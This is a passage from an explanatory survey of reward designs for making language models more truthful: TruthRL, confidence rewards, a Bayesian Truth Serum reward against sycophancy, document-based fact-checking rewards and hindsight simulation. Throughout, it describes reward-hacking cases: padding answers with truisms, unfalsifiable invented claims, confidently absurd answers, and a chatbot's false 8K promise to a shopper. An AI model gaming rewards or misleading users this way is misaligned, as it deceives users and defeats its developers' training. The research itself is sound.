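| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| RLHF | 21.8 / 62.5 | 20.7 / 57.8 | 41.8 / 45.6 | 42.9 / 49.6 |
| RLKF | 16.5 / 39.1 | 24.9 / 34.7 | 31.3 / 18.7 | 37.0 / 35.4 |
| TruthRL, two-way reward | 28.6 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| TruthRL, three-way reward | 18.6 / 12.9 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

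On CRAG with retrieval, the Llama model trained with RLHF answers 52.7% of questions correctly and 39.7% incorrectly, while the one trained with TruthRL answers 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly. Most of the fall in wrong answers comes from abstentions, which rise from 7.6% to 24.0%. When the TruthRL model answers, it is right about 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the RLHF model.

With Qwen, TruthRL's average accuracy is 3.2 points lower than RLHF's when the model answers from memory and 4.2 points lower with retrieval. But it makes about 50 fewer false statements per hundred questions from memory and about 31 fewer with retrieval, a trade that most users would presumably accept.

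Wei and colleagues score each result by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right, and call this truthfulness. It is TruthRL's average training reward multiplied by 100, so every method trained on something else is at a disadvantage. Even so, R-Tuning beats TruthRL when Qwen answers from memory, scoring −0.9 against −1.6 on NaturalQuestions and −0.7 against −1.7 on MuSiQue. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both methods. It would also beat TruthRL on MuSiQue in all four settings, since TruthRL is wrong there more often than it is right.

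Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues allow for this by weighting the three outcomes, although their main results subtract as much for a wrong answer as they add for a right one. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −w and an abstention scores 0. Using the averages for Qwen answering from memory, TruthRL beats RLHF once w exceeds about 0.06. R-Tuning, which answers only a fifth of the questions, beats TruthRL once w exceeds 5.5. In Kalai's scheme, a penalty of 5.5 corresponds to answering only when more than 85% sure. TruthRL was trained with a threshold of 50%, and a higher reward for abstention might have produced a more careful model.

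### How strong the RLHF baseline was

Wei and colleagues report learning rates, batch sizes and sampling settings for their own method and several baselines, but they name no reward model or preference data for RLHF. A reader can't tell who or what compared the answers, whether the raters could see the reference answers, or whether they were told to prefer "I don't know" to a falsehood.

The results suggest that the RLHF baseline was weak, at least when the model answered from memory. In that setting, RLHF cut Llama's average accuracy from 32.1% to 20.7% and increased its wrong answers. With retrieval, RLHF raised accuracy from 37.7% to 42.9% and reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6%. TruthRL beat this baseline by a large margin, but a better RLHF run, with raters who checked the facts, might have closed much of the gap.

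The two versions of TruthRL allow a much cleaner comparison because they differ only in the reward for abstaining. With Llama and retrieval, switching from the two-way to the three-way reward lowers wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. The two-way reward also scores truth, and it produced the most right answers in every column of the table. But in three of the four columns it also produced more wrong answers than RLHF. Rewarding truth therefore reliably reduced false statements only when the reward also distinguished abstaining from answering wrongly.

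### Checks on the judge, the questions and the reward

A model trained against a judge may learn to score well with that judge without becoming more truthful. Wei and colleagues therefore regraded the CRAG answers with two models from other families, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma3-27B. The scores shifted slightly, but TruthRL still had the fewest wrong answers and the highest truthfulness under every judge, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge. All the judges were instructed to treat a reference answer as correct and compare answers with it, so the test provides little evidence about questions that have no reference answer.

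When the researchers replaced the judge with simple string matching in training, the model almost stopped answering. String matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering. On CRAG the resulting model was wrong 3.6% of the time, which would rank it first on hallucination rate alone, but its truthfulness score of −3.6 means it got almost nothing right.

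They also tried questions that invite guessing by including the options, such as "Which is larger, A or B?"

| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 49.5% | 39.8% | 10.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 48.5% | 0% |
| RFT | 51.5% | 38.8% | 9.7% |
| R-Tuning | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| TruthRL | 68.9% | 16.5% | 14.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 103 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, TruthRL's gain here came mostly from correct answers, and its abstention rate was only four points higher than the untrained model's. On a different subset of CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or the two-way reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

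Wei and colleagues tried adjusting the reward for what the model knows, by giving abstentions +1 instead of 0 on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Combined with the two-way reward, this cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%. Combined with the three-way reward, it left wrong answers about the same and lowered average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. The sampled groups apparently already contained the information about what the model knows.

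The algorithm also made a difference. The researchers ran DPO on pairs ordered by truth, with correct answers above wrong ones and abstentions above wrong answers on the hopeless questions. One round left Llama with 51.1% wrong answers. Further rounds with fresh pairs cut this to 31.7% by the third, with about the same accuracy as TruthRL, but a fourth round undid much of the progress. Since both methods rewarded truth, the gap between 31.7% and TruthRL's 18.8% has to come from how they trained.

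Larger models gained less from TruthRL. On CRAG with retrieval, it cut wrong answers by 24 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but by only 9 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made fewer errors to begin with. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with TruthRL answered 21.0% of questions wrong across the four test sets, compared with 28.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). But GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly, about 65% compared with 51%.

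The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can be rewarded for a correct answer that it reached through poor reasoning. Asked how often the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, one model answered zero because none of its documents mentioned a win. The answer was correct, and the judge accepted it. Training on final answers still raised the share of CRAG responses with useful reasoning from 50.2% to 56.6%. In one variant, adding a separate reward for reasoning raised it to 59.1% but lowered truthfulness by about one point.

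### Rewards for stated confidence

"I don't know" doesn't tell the user whether the model had a 45% chance of being right or a 5% chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and to state its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which researchers developed to check weather forecasts. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model said it was 90% sure and −0.01 if it said 10%. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%.

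If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

Whichever answer it gives, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward creates both incentives and that other bounded scoring rules can give similar rewards.

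The logarithm, a common scoring rule, is unbounded. Wei and colleagues give the reward used in Rewarding Doubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, as log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This also makes honest confidence the best policy for any given answer. But the expected reward at q = p is

p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained on calibration alone may learn to do this. Adding a point for correctness doesn't solve the problem. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt would still earn less than a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of success was below about 65%.

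Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They took 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA and altered the text accompanying each question so that it contained both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

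| Model | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: right answers | Six other test sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

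The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the six unfamiliar test sets, training with the confidence reward improved calibration, while training with right-or-wrong rewards worsened it. The improvement came mainly from the reward, since using the same prompt to ask the right-or-wrong model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

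In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, accuracy again barely changed (72.7% compared with 72.9%), while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

An average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence attached to each distinct answer. Since only one can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets, so the model still gave fairly high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

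Wei and colleagues object that confidence scores don't remove false statements by themselves, because the model always answers, but they regard the approach as complementary to their own. A developer could hide every answer below a chosen confidence and change the cut-off later without retraining, which a fixed abstention reward doesn't allow. It isn't known whether this would beat TruthRL, because Damani and colleagues compared their method with other ways of rewarding or estimating correctness, but not with TruthRL or RLHF.

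### A reward without an answer key

All these rewards need reference answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) try to do without them by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The idea is that someone who sincerely holds an opinion has evidence that others hold it too. People of the opposite opinion lack that evidence, so he should expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common his answer is.

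Here the respondents are 64 answers sampled from one model for the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated an opinion. The reward for a response that gives answer k is

log(x_k / y_k) − KL(x ‖ the response's own prediction),

where x_k is the share of the group that gave answer k and y_k is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). The second term penalises inaccurate predictions.

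Suppose the user believes that muscle can turn into fat. Of the 64 responses, 16 agree and 48 say that it can't, and each response includes a prediction that 40% will agree. Agreement is rarer than predicted, so each agreeing response scores log(0.25/0.40) = −0.47 on the first term, and each disagreeing one scores log(0.75/0.60) = +0.22. The prediction penalty is 0.05 for every response. GRPO then makes agreement less likely, without anyone having to look up whether muscle can turn into fat.

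If every response had predicted only 10% agreement, agreeing answers would have been surprisingly common, and training would have made the model more sycophantic. The second term is meant to prevent this by pulling predictions towards the actual share of agreeing answers. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the predictions became accurate, and it did in four of their five runs with this kind of reward.

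They prove that, in large groups and on average over questions, an answer that merely follows the user receives a lower reward than an honest one. The theorem only compares rewards, under assumptions about how the model forms its answers, so it doesn't prove that GRPO will make the model less sycophantic. A group in which every response gives the opposite of what the model believes would score as well on the first term as an honest group. If all responses are identical, none receives a reward and training stops.

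The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions with the help of ChatGPT and paired each with a user opinion meant to invite sycophancy. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, on 800 of the questions and tested it on 100. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which the model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion. Before training, this share was 23%.

| Training method | Uses correct answers | Sycophancy afterwards | Change in accuracy under pressure, in points | Training compute, in units of 10¹⁷ operations |
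|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with a reward for correct answers | Yes | 5% | +17 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic user opinions | Yes | 1% | +22 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning of selected attention heads | Yes | 3% | +19 | 0.1 |
| SMART, which trains on searched reasoning paths | Yes | 17% | 0 | At least 1.1 |

The model's accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93% without an answer key. But where correct answers are available, simple fine-tuning did at least as well with about one eightieth of the compute. The experiment didn't include RLHF as a comparison, so it doesn't show whether the reward works better than training on human preferences.

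The method also worked less well on other models. Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the test on four more models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found a clear reduction in only one, Phi-3. Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 changed little. For Phi-3, the automatic rule had selected a version that gave the same answer whatever the user said, so they used the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. On a separate test with five rounds of pressure from the user, all five models held out longer on average, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Each training run used a single random seed.

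The reason for the success on SmolLM3 is also uncertain. Training on the full reward cut sycophancy by 19 points, but training on the prediction term alone cut it by 14, even though that term doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues say their theory can't explain this.

Another limit, which more training wouldn't remove, is that the reward favours what the model has learned, right or wrong. SmolLM3 had evidently learned most of the correct answers already. If a model had instead learned that muscle turns into fat, its honest answers would repeat the error, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve it. The reward could even make matters worse when the user is right, since it would train the model to keep its wrong answer when corrected.

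## Training experiments that check long answers against documents

A short factual answer is right, wrong or an abstention, but a one-page biography can make thirty claims, some true, some false and some that no available document mentions. There is also no reference answer to compare the biography with. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024) that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check a single biography. Researchers therefore use language models to check the answers against Wikipedia or web pages.

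A model can also raise its accuracy by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that giving one correct fact is much easier than giving fifty without a mistake, although both answers are 100% accurate. Experiments on long answers therefore have to measure how much the model tells the user as well as how often it is wrong.

### Two ways to score ten claims

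In claim-by-claim scoring, a language model splits the answer into small statements, and a search retrieves passages about each one. A model then decides whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or do neither. The score is the share of statements that the passages support. FActScore uses passages from Wikipedia, and VeriScore uses Google results.

Whole-answer scoring retrieves passages for the answer as a whole and uses a model to check whether anything in the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

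Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a local architect, and the answer makes ten claims. Documents support seven, contradict one (her year of birth), and don't mention two (that she played the cello and that she hated lifts). The two methods score this answer and some variations on it as follows.

| Version of the answer | Claim by claim | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0 |
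| Without the wrong year of birth | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1 |
| Without the wrong year, the cello and the lifts | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1 |
| Only "She was an architect" | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 |
| All ten claims plus twenty true statements about architecture | 27/30 = 0.90 | 0 |
| An invented story about her dog instead of the wrong year | 7/10 = 0.70 | 1 |

Padding an answer with truisms raises its claim-by-claim score but not its whole-answer score, because the answer still contains the wrong year. However, whole-answer scoring gives full marks to the story about the dog, because no document contradicts it. It also gives an answer with one error the same score as an answer with nine, so a GRPO group provides no training signal if every answer in it contains an error.

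Both methods give full marks to the one-line answer. Whole-answer scoring favours short answers even without any attempt to exploit it. If documents contradict 5% of claims, independently of one another, a five-claim answer passes 77% of the time and a thirty-claim answer only 21%. At a small β, the optimal policy drops the answers that fail and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If the reference model wrote the five-claim answer 10% of the time and the thirty-claim answer otherwise, the optimal policy would write the five-claim answer 29% of the time.

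Claim-by-claim scoring is also slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured a FActScore evaluation that took 198 seconds and about 52 searches when its steps ran one after another. Scoring against a checklist prepared before training took 57 seconds and needed no searches. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the searches but ran the steps in parallel, which cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

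### An early comparison with RLHF

Tian and colleagues were among the first to directly compare a truthfulness reward with RLHF. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scored them with FActScore, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The prompts asked for biographies of well-known people or information about common medical conditions, and the test used 125 people and 100 conditions that were not in the training data. For the RLHF model, they used Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences.

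The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer.

| Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| DPO on FActScore | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| DPO on the model's own confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

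Compared with RLHF, training on FActScore cut the share of incorrect facts from 22.6% to 12.0% in biographies and from 38.1% to 19.1% in medical answers. (The abstract gives the reduction for biographies as 53%, but these percentages imply 47%.) Biographies had about two fewer correct facts each, while medical answers had almost four more.

The last row shows a version that needs no documents. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a Llama model, and scores the claim by how often the most common answer appears. On biographies, it was only slightly more accurate than RLHF and gave about half as many correct facts.

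This was not a controlled comparison. Llama-2-Chat is a general chatbot, while the FActScore model was trained on the same two kinds of question as the test, using the same scoring method. The training may also have made answers less readable, since GPT-4 judged the FActScore model's answers more fluent than the imitation-trained model's in only 33% of cases.

In the same study, Tian and colleagues ran a better test of whether the method transfers. They took Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, trained it further on FActScore pairs from one subject and tested it on the other. Accuracy rose slightly, from 77.4% to 79.6% on biographies and from 61.9% to 63.5% on medical questions.

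Researchers have since used newer models and a wider range of questions, and replaced fixed pairs with reinforcement learning on the model's latest answers. They have also compared truth and preference scores on the same data.

### Reordering preference pairs by truth

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started with a public set of preference pairs labelled by people and judge models. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or not, and the researchers added false variants of true answers. Where the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. For pairs with one true and one false answer, they also changed the DPO loss to

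−log σ(β(m − λ)),

where m measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer relative to the reference model. With λ = 100, the loss stays high until the policy strongly favours the true answer. All other pairs keep the ordinary loss.

GPT-4o-mini then graded answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO corrected for truth |
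|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary preference training made five of the seven models less factual. The corrected version did better than ordinary training on all seven, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the misordered pairs alone, without changing the loss, cut the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%.

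This comparison is much closer than the one Llama-2-Chat allowed, because the models, prompts and algorithm are the same. But the same judge model labelled the training data and graded the final answers. Chaduvula and colleagues also balanced their data across the combinations of true and false answers, so ordinary DPO may have trained on more false answers marked as preferred than raters would normally produce. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with its own answer key, partly addresses the problem of using the same judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after the corrected version.

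When both answers were true or both were false, the corrected version kept the order from the original preference ratings, so it still relied partly on them.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used whole-answer scoring, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They started with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models that their developer had already fully trained. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and used GPT-4.1 to select those that called for checkable facts.

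Before training, the researchers saved up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search picked the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the answer contradicted them. GRPO then compared eight answers per prompt. Checking the whole answer at once made scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

They compared this with five alternatives. One was the untrained model. Two learned from a fixed set of answers that VeriScore had graded, one by imitating the best answer (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by DPO on pairs. The last two used GRPO with a different reward, either VeriScore or a judge model's rating of general quality from 0 to 10.

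Four tests measured false statements. Biography and WildHallucination, which covers people, places and other real-world subjects, require long answers. PopQA and GPQA require short answers, and the model could say "I don't know" on these two. The table shows the percentage of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers and the percentage of its short answers that were incorrect.

| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | Mean, long answers | PopQA | GPQA |
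|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO on VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 |
| GRPO, general-quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| GRPO, whole-answer reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

The paper gives two starting error rates for long answers. Its table shows that the 76.2% in the introduction is for Biography alone, while 61.9% is the mean of the two long-answer tests. The 39.3% reduction in the abstract is the relative drop in that mean, from 61.9% to 37.5%. The abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

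On Biography, answers shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the improvement did not come from giving less correct information. The tests counted a claim as incorrect if documents did not support it, which is stricter than the training reward, so the model can't have achieved these results by replacing errors with invented claims that no document mentions.

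Ten more tests measured whether the model was still useful. Three covered chat and following instructions (AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and IFEval), three covered reasoning (BBH, GSM8K and Minerva) and two covered programming (HumanEval and MBPP). The other two were PopQA and GPQA again, with the model told to give its best guess. The average score was 61.6 before training, 62.2 with the whole-answer reward and 59.6 with VeriScore.

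The largest difference was on AlpacaEval, where a judge model estimates which answers people would prefer. From a starting score of 54.7, the whole-answer reward lowered the score by 1.4%, to 53.9, and VeriScore lowered it by 22.8%, to 42.2. In the researchers' examples, the model trained with VeriScore had shifted towards vague, high-level statements that were easy to support. A binary version of VeriScore, which gave 1 point above a threshold of 0.5, also reduced quality.

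For short answers, the whole-answer reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. By the rule for abstention rewards, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 100%, so the reward alone never favors answering over abstaining. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

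The KL penalty matters just as much for long answers. In one experiment with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.001, the model collapsed into brief, uninformative replies, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without collapsing, so a value that is safe for one model may be too low for another.

### The general-quality judge

Of the alternatives in this experiment, the run with the general-quality judge is closest to RLHF, though none is RLHF itself. Its reward reflected overall quality, much as a preference reward does, and it used the same starting model and algorithm as the whole-answer run. It raised the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, and from 66.2% to 68.1% on Qwen3-4B.

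The judge's ratings may explain this. In one of the researchers' examples, correcting the factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1 points out of 10, because the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage. Training on such ratings does little to teach a model to leave out doubtful details.

However, the run was a weak example of preference training. The AlpacaEval score, which should benefit most from a reward for general quality, rose only from 54.7 to 55.0. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 87.2 to 82.2. No human took part, and the judge rated answers one at a time, whereas RLHF learns from comparisons. The experiment shows that a truth score beat one automated quality score at reducing errors, but a reward model trained on careful human comparisons might have done better than this judge.

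### Precision, detail and relevance together

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to repair claim-by-claim scoring by adding terms for what it leaves out. If an answer makes T claims and documents support F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's, otherwise 0].

The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The relevance term was needed to discourage off-topic answers like one from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

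They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers were better than the starting model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
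| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision was also the one whose answers GPT-4o preferred least often. Its answers were full of general facts that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points and raised the win rate above 50%. The researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model. It still made 23% more supported claims than the starting model, and the share of its claims that were supported was 23.1 percentage points higher.

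Training on precision alone did not reduce detail here. The answers made fewer claims in total, about 40 instead of 46, but the number of supported claims rose. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with thirty correct claims scores 0.97.

The algorithm also affected the trade-off. DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The relevance term is a judge's preference between two answers, so the successful recipe combines truth and preference. The study did not include an RLHF model for comparison or a human check of the results.

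Other papers try different ways to stop models from gaming precision. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the information each answer should cover and rewards the model for covering it. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, groups repeated claims so that the model can't dilute its errors by restating a safe fact. It also adjusts the penalty for false claims based on how well the answer does on the medical task.

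### A repetition with smaller gains

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran both reinforcement-learning rewards as baselines for their own method. They tested five models on five sets of long-answer questions, with GPT-5 as the fact-checker. For Qwen3-8B, the average share of unsupported claims was 39.8% before training, 37.3% with the whole-answer reward and 39.7% with the VeriScore-based one. On Biography, the whole-answer reward raised the share slightly, from 69.3% to 70.4%. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.2% to 45.8% for the same model on the same benchmark.

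The two studies checked facts differently, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Even so, the gap is large enough that the original figures are not a reliable guide to what another team would get. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rewards hardly changed the share of unsupported claims, but with the whole-answer reward, a measure of how many correct facts the answers contained rose from 67.7 to 81.0 out of 100.

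Luo and colleagues got larger reductions in unsupported claims without reinforcement learning. They used VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to rely only on the reliable steps, and trained the model to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers. Unsupported claims from Qwen3-8B fell to 29.2%, but the answers again lost some detail, with the measure of correct facts dropping from 79.4 to 73.1.

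### Agreement with documents and truth

All the document-based scores measure agreement with sources, and sources can be wrong. If a search about the diabetes supplement returned only the seller's web pages, the claim that it cures diabetes would pass. Training could then make the model more likely to repeat that claim.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the model only on agreement with documents, and its wrong answers fell sharply on PopQA and GPQA, two short-answer tests whose answer keys don't depend on the retrieved pages. Agreement was therefore a good enough stand-in for truth to reduce real errors. But the training didn't teach the model many new facts. When it had to guess, its accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

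The objection also applies to human raters, who would have to consult sources to check an unfamiliar claim. A developer can at least inspect and replace the documents behind an automated score. But the experiments were skewed towards subjects that are easy to look up. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, and Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages. The results are therefore little guide to disputed, recent or obscure questions, where documents are least reliable.

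In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records, with separate rewards for matching the recorded diagnosis and for reasoning supported by the patient's records or retrieved texts. With both rewards, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's diagnoses that were correct and supported by evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%.

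The two goals conflicted slightly. Training the same model for correctness alone gave a diagnostic score of 57.5 out of 100 and a grounding score of 56.4. Adding the reward for evidence raised the grounding score to 77.0 but lowered the diagnostic score to 54.5. Tamo and colleagues warn that their reward doesn't check whether the evidence is right, and that a wrong conclusion can look more authoritative with citations.

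## Simulations, user studies and a deployed case that score consequences

Checking an answer against documents shows whether sources support its claims, but not whether following it helped the user. Some researchers therefore want to score what happens after the user acts. For example, a chatbot might persuade a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) to buy one without it. The shopper may be happy with the chatbot until the television arrives and he sees that it lacks 8K.

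In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots trained on ratings given before that moment with chatbots trained on ratings given after it. A language model played the customers and supplied the training ratings, and 200 people later tried two of the finished chatbots.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Write EU(s, z) for the utility a user can expect when the world is in state s and the conversation has left him in state of mind z. His state of mind matters because it determines what he buys. Liang and colleagues then define

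foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from what the user now believes;

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes.

The chatbot's words change what the user believes, so a false promise can raise the foresight value. The promise doesn't change the television, so it can't raise the hindsight value by changing beliefs, as long as the world model isn't given the conversation. The words still affect the hindsight value by changing what the user buys, as good advice should.

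Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. An honest chatbot tells him that none has 8K, so he buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest one tells him that the cheapest set has 8K. If he believes this with probability p, he expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from buying it, so the lie looks better to him than the truth whenever p is above one half. If p is 0.9, he expects 0.8, but once he owns the television the purchase scores −1, however sure he was.

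Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works even with an inaccurate world model, since the chatbot's words can't cause the inaccuracies. That removes the reason to make false promises, but the inaccuracies can still affect training. For example, if the world model wrongly treated televisions with no listed resolution as 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them.

Hindsight also has to cover enough later steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and rewards shrink by a factor γ per step into the future, then according to their theorem, outcomes after step N can shift a comparison between two answers by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is 9 for a rater who sees only the present, 3.1 for one who sees ten steps ahead, and 0.05 for one who sees fifty. A rater who sees far enough ahead and follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses almost as if he had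 seen every outcome, provided that the outcomes he sees are the real ones.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

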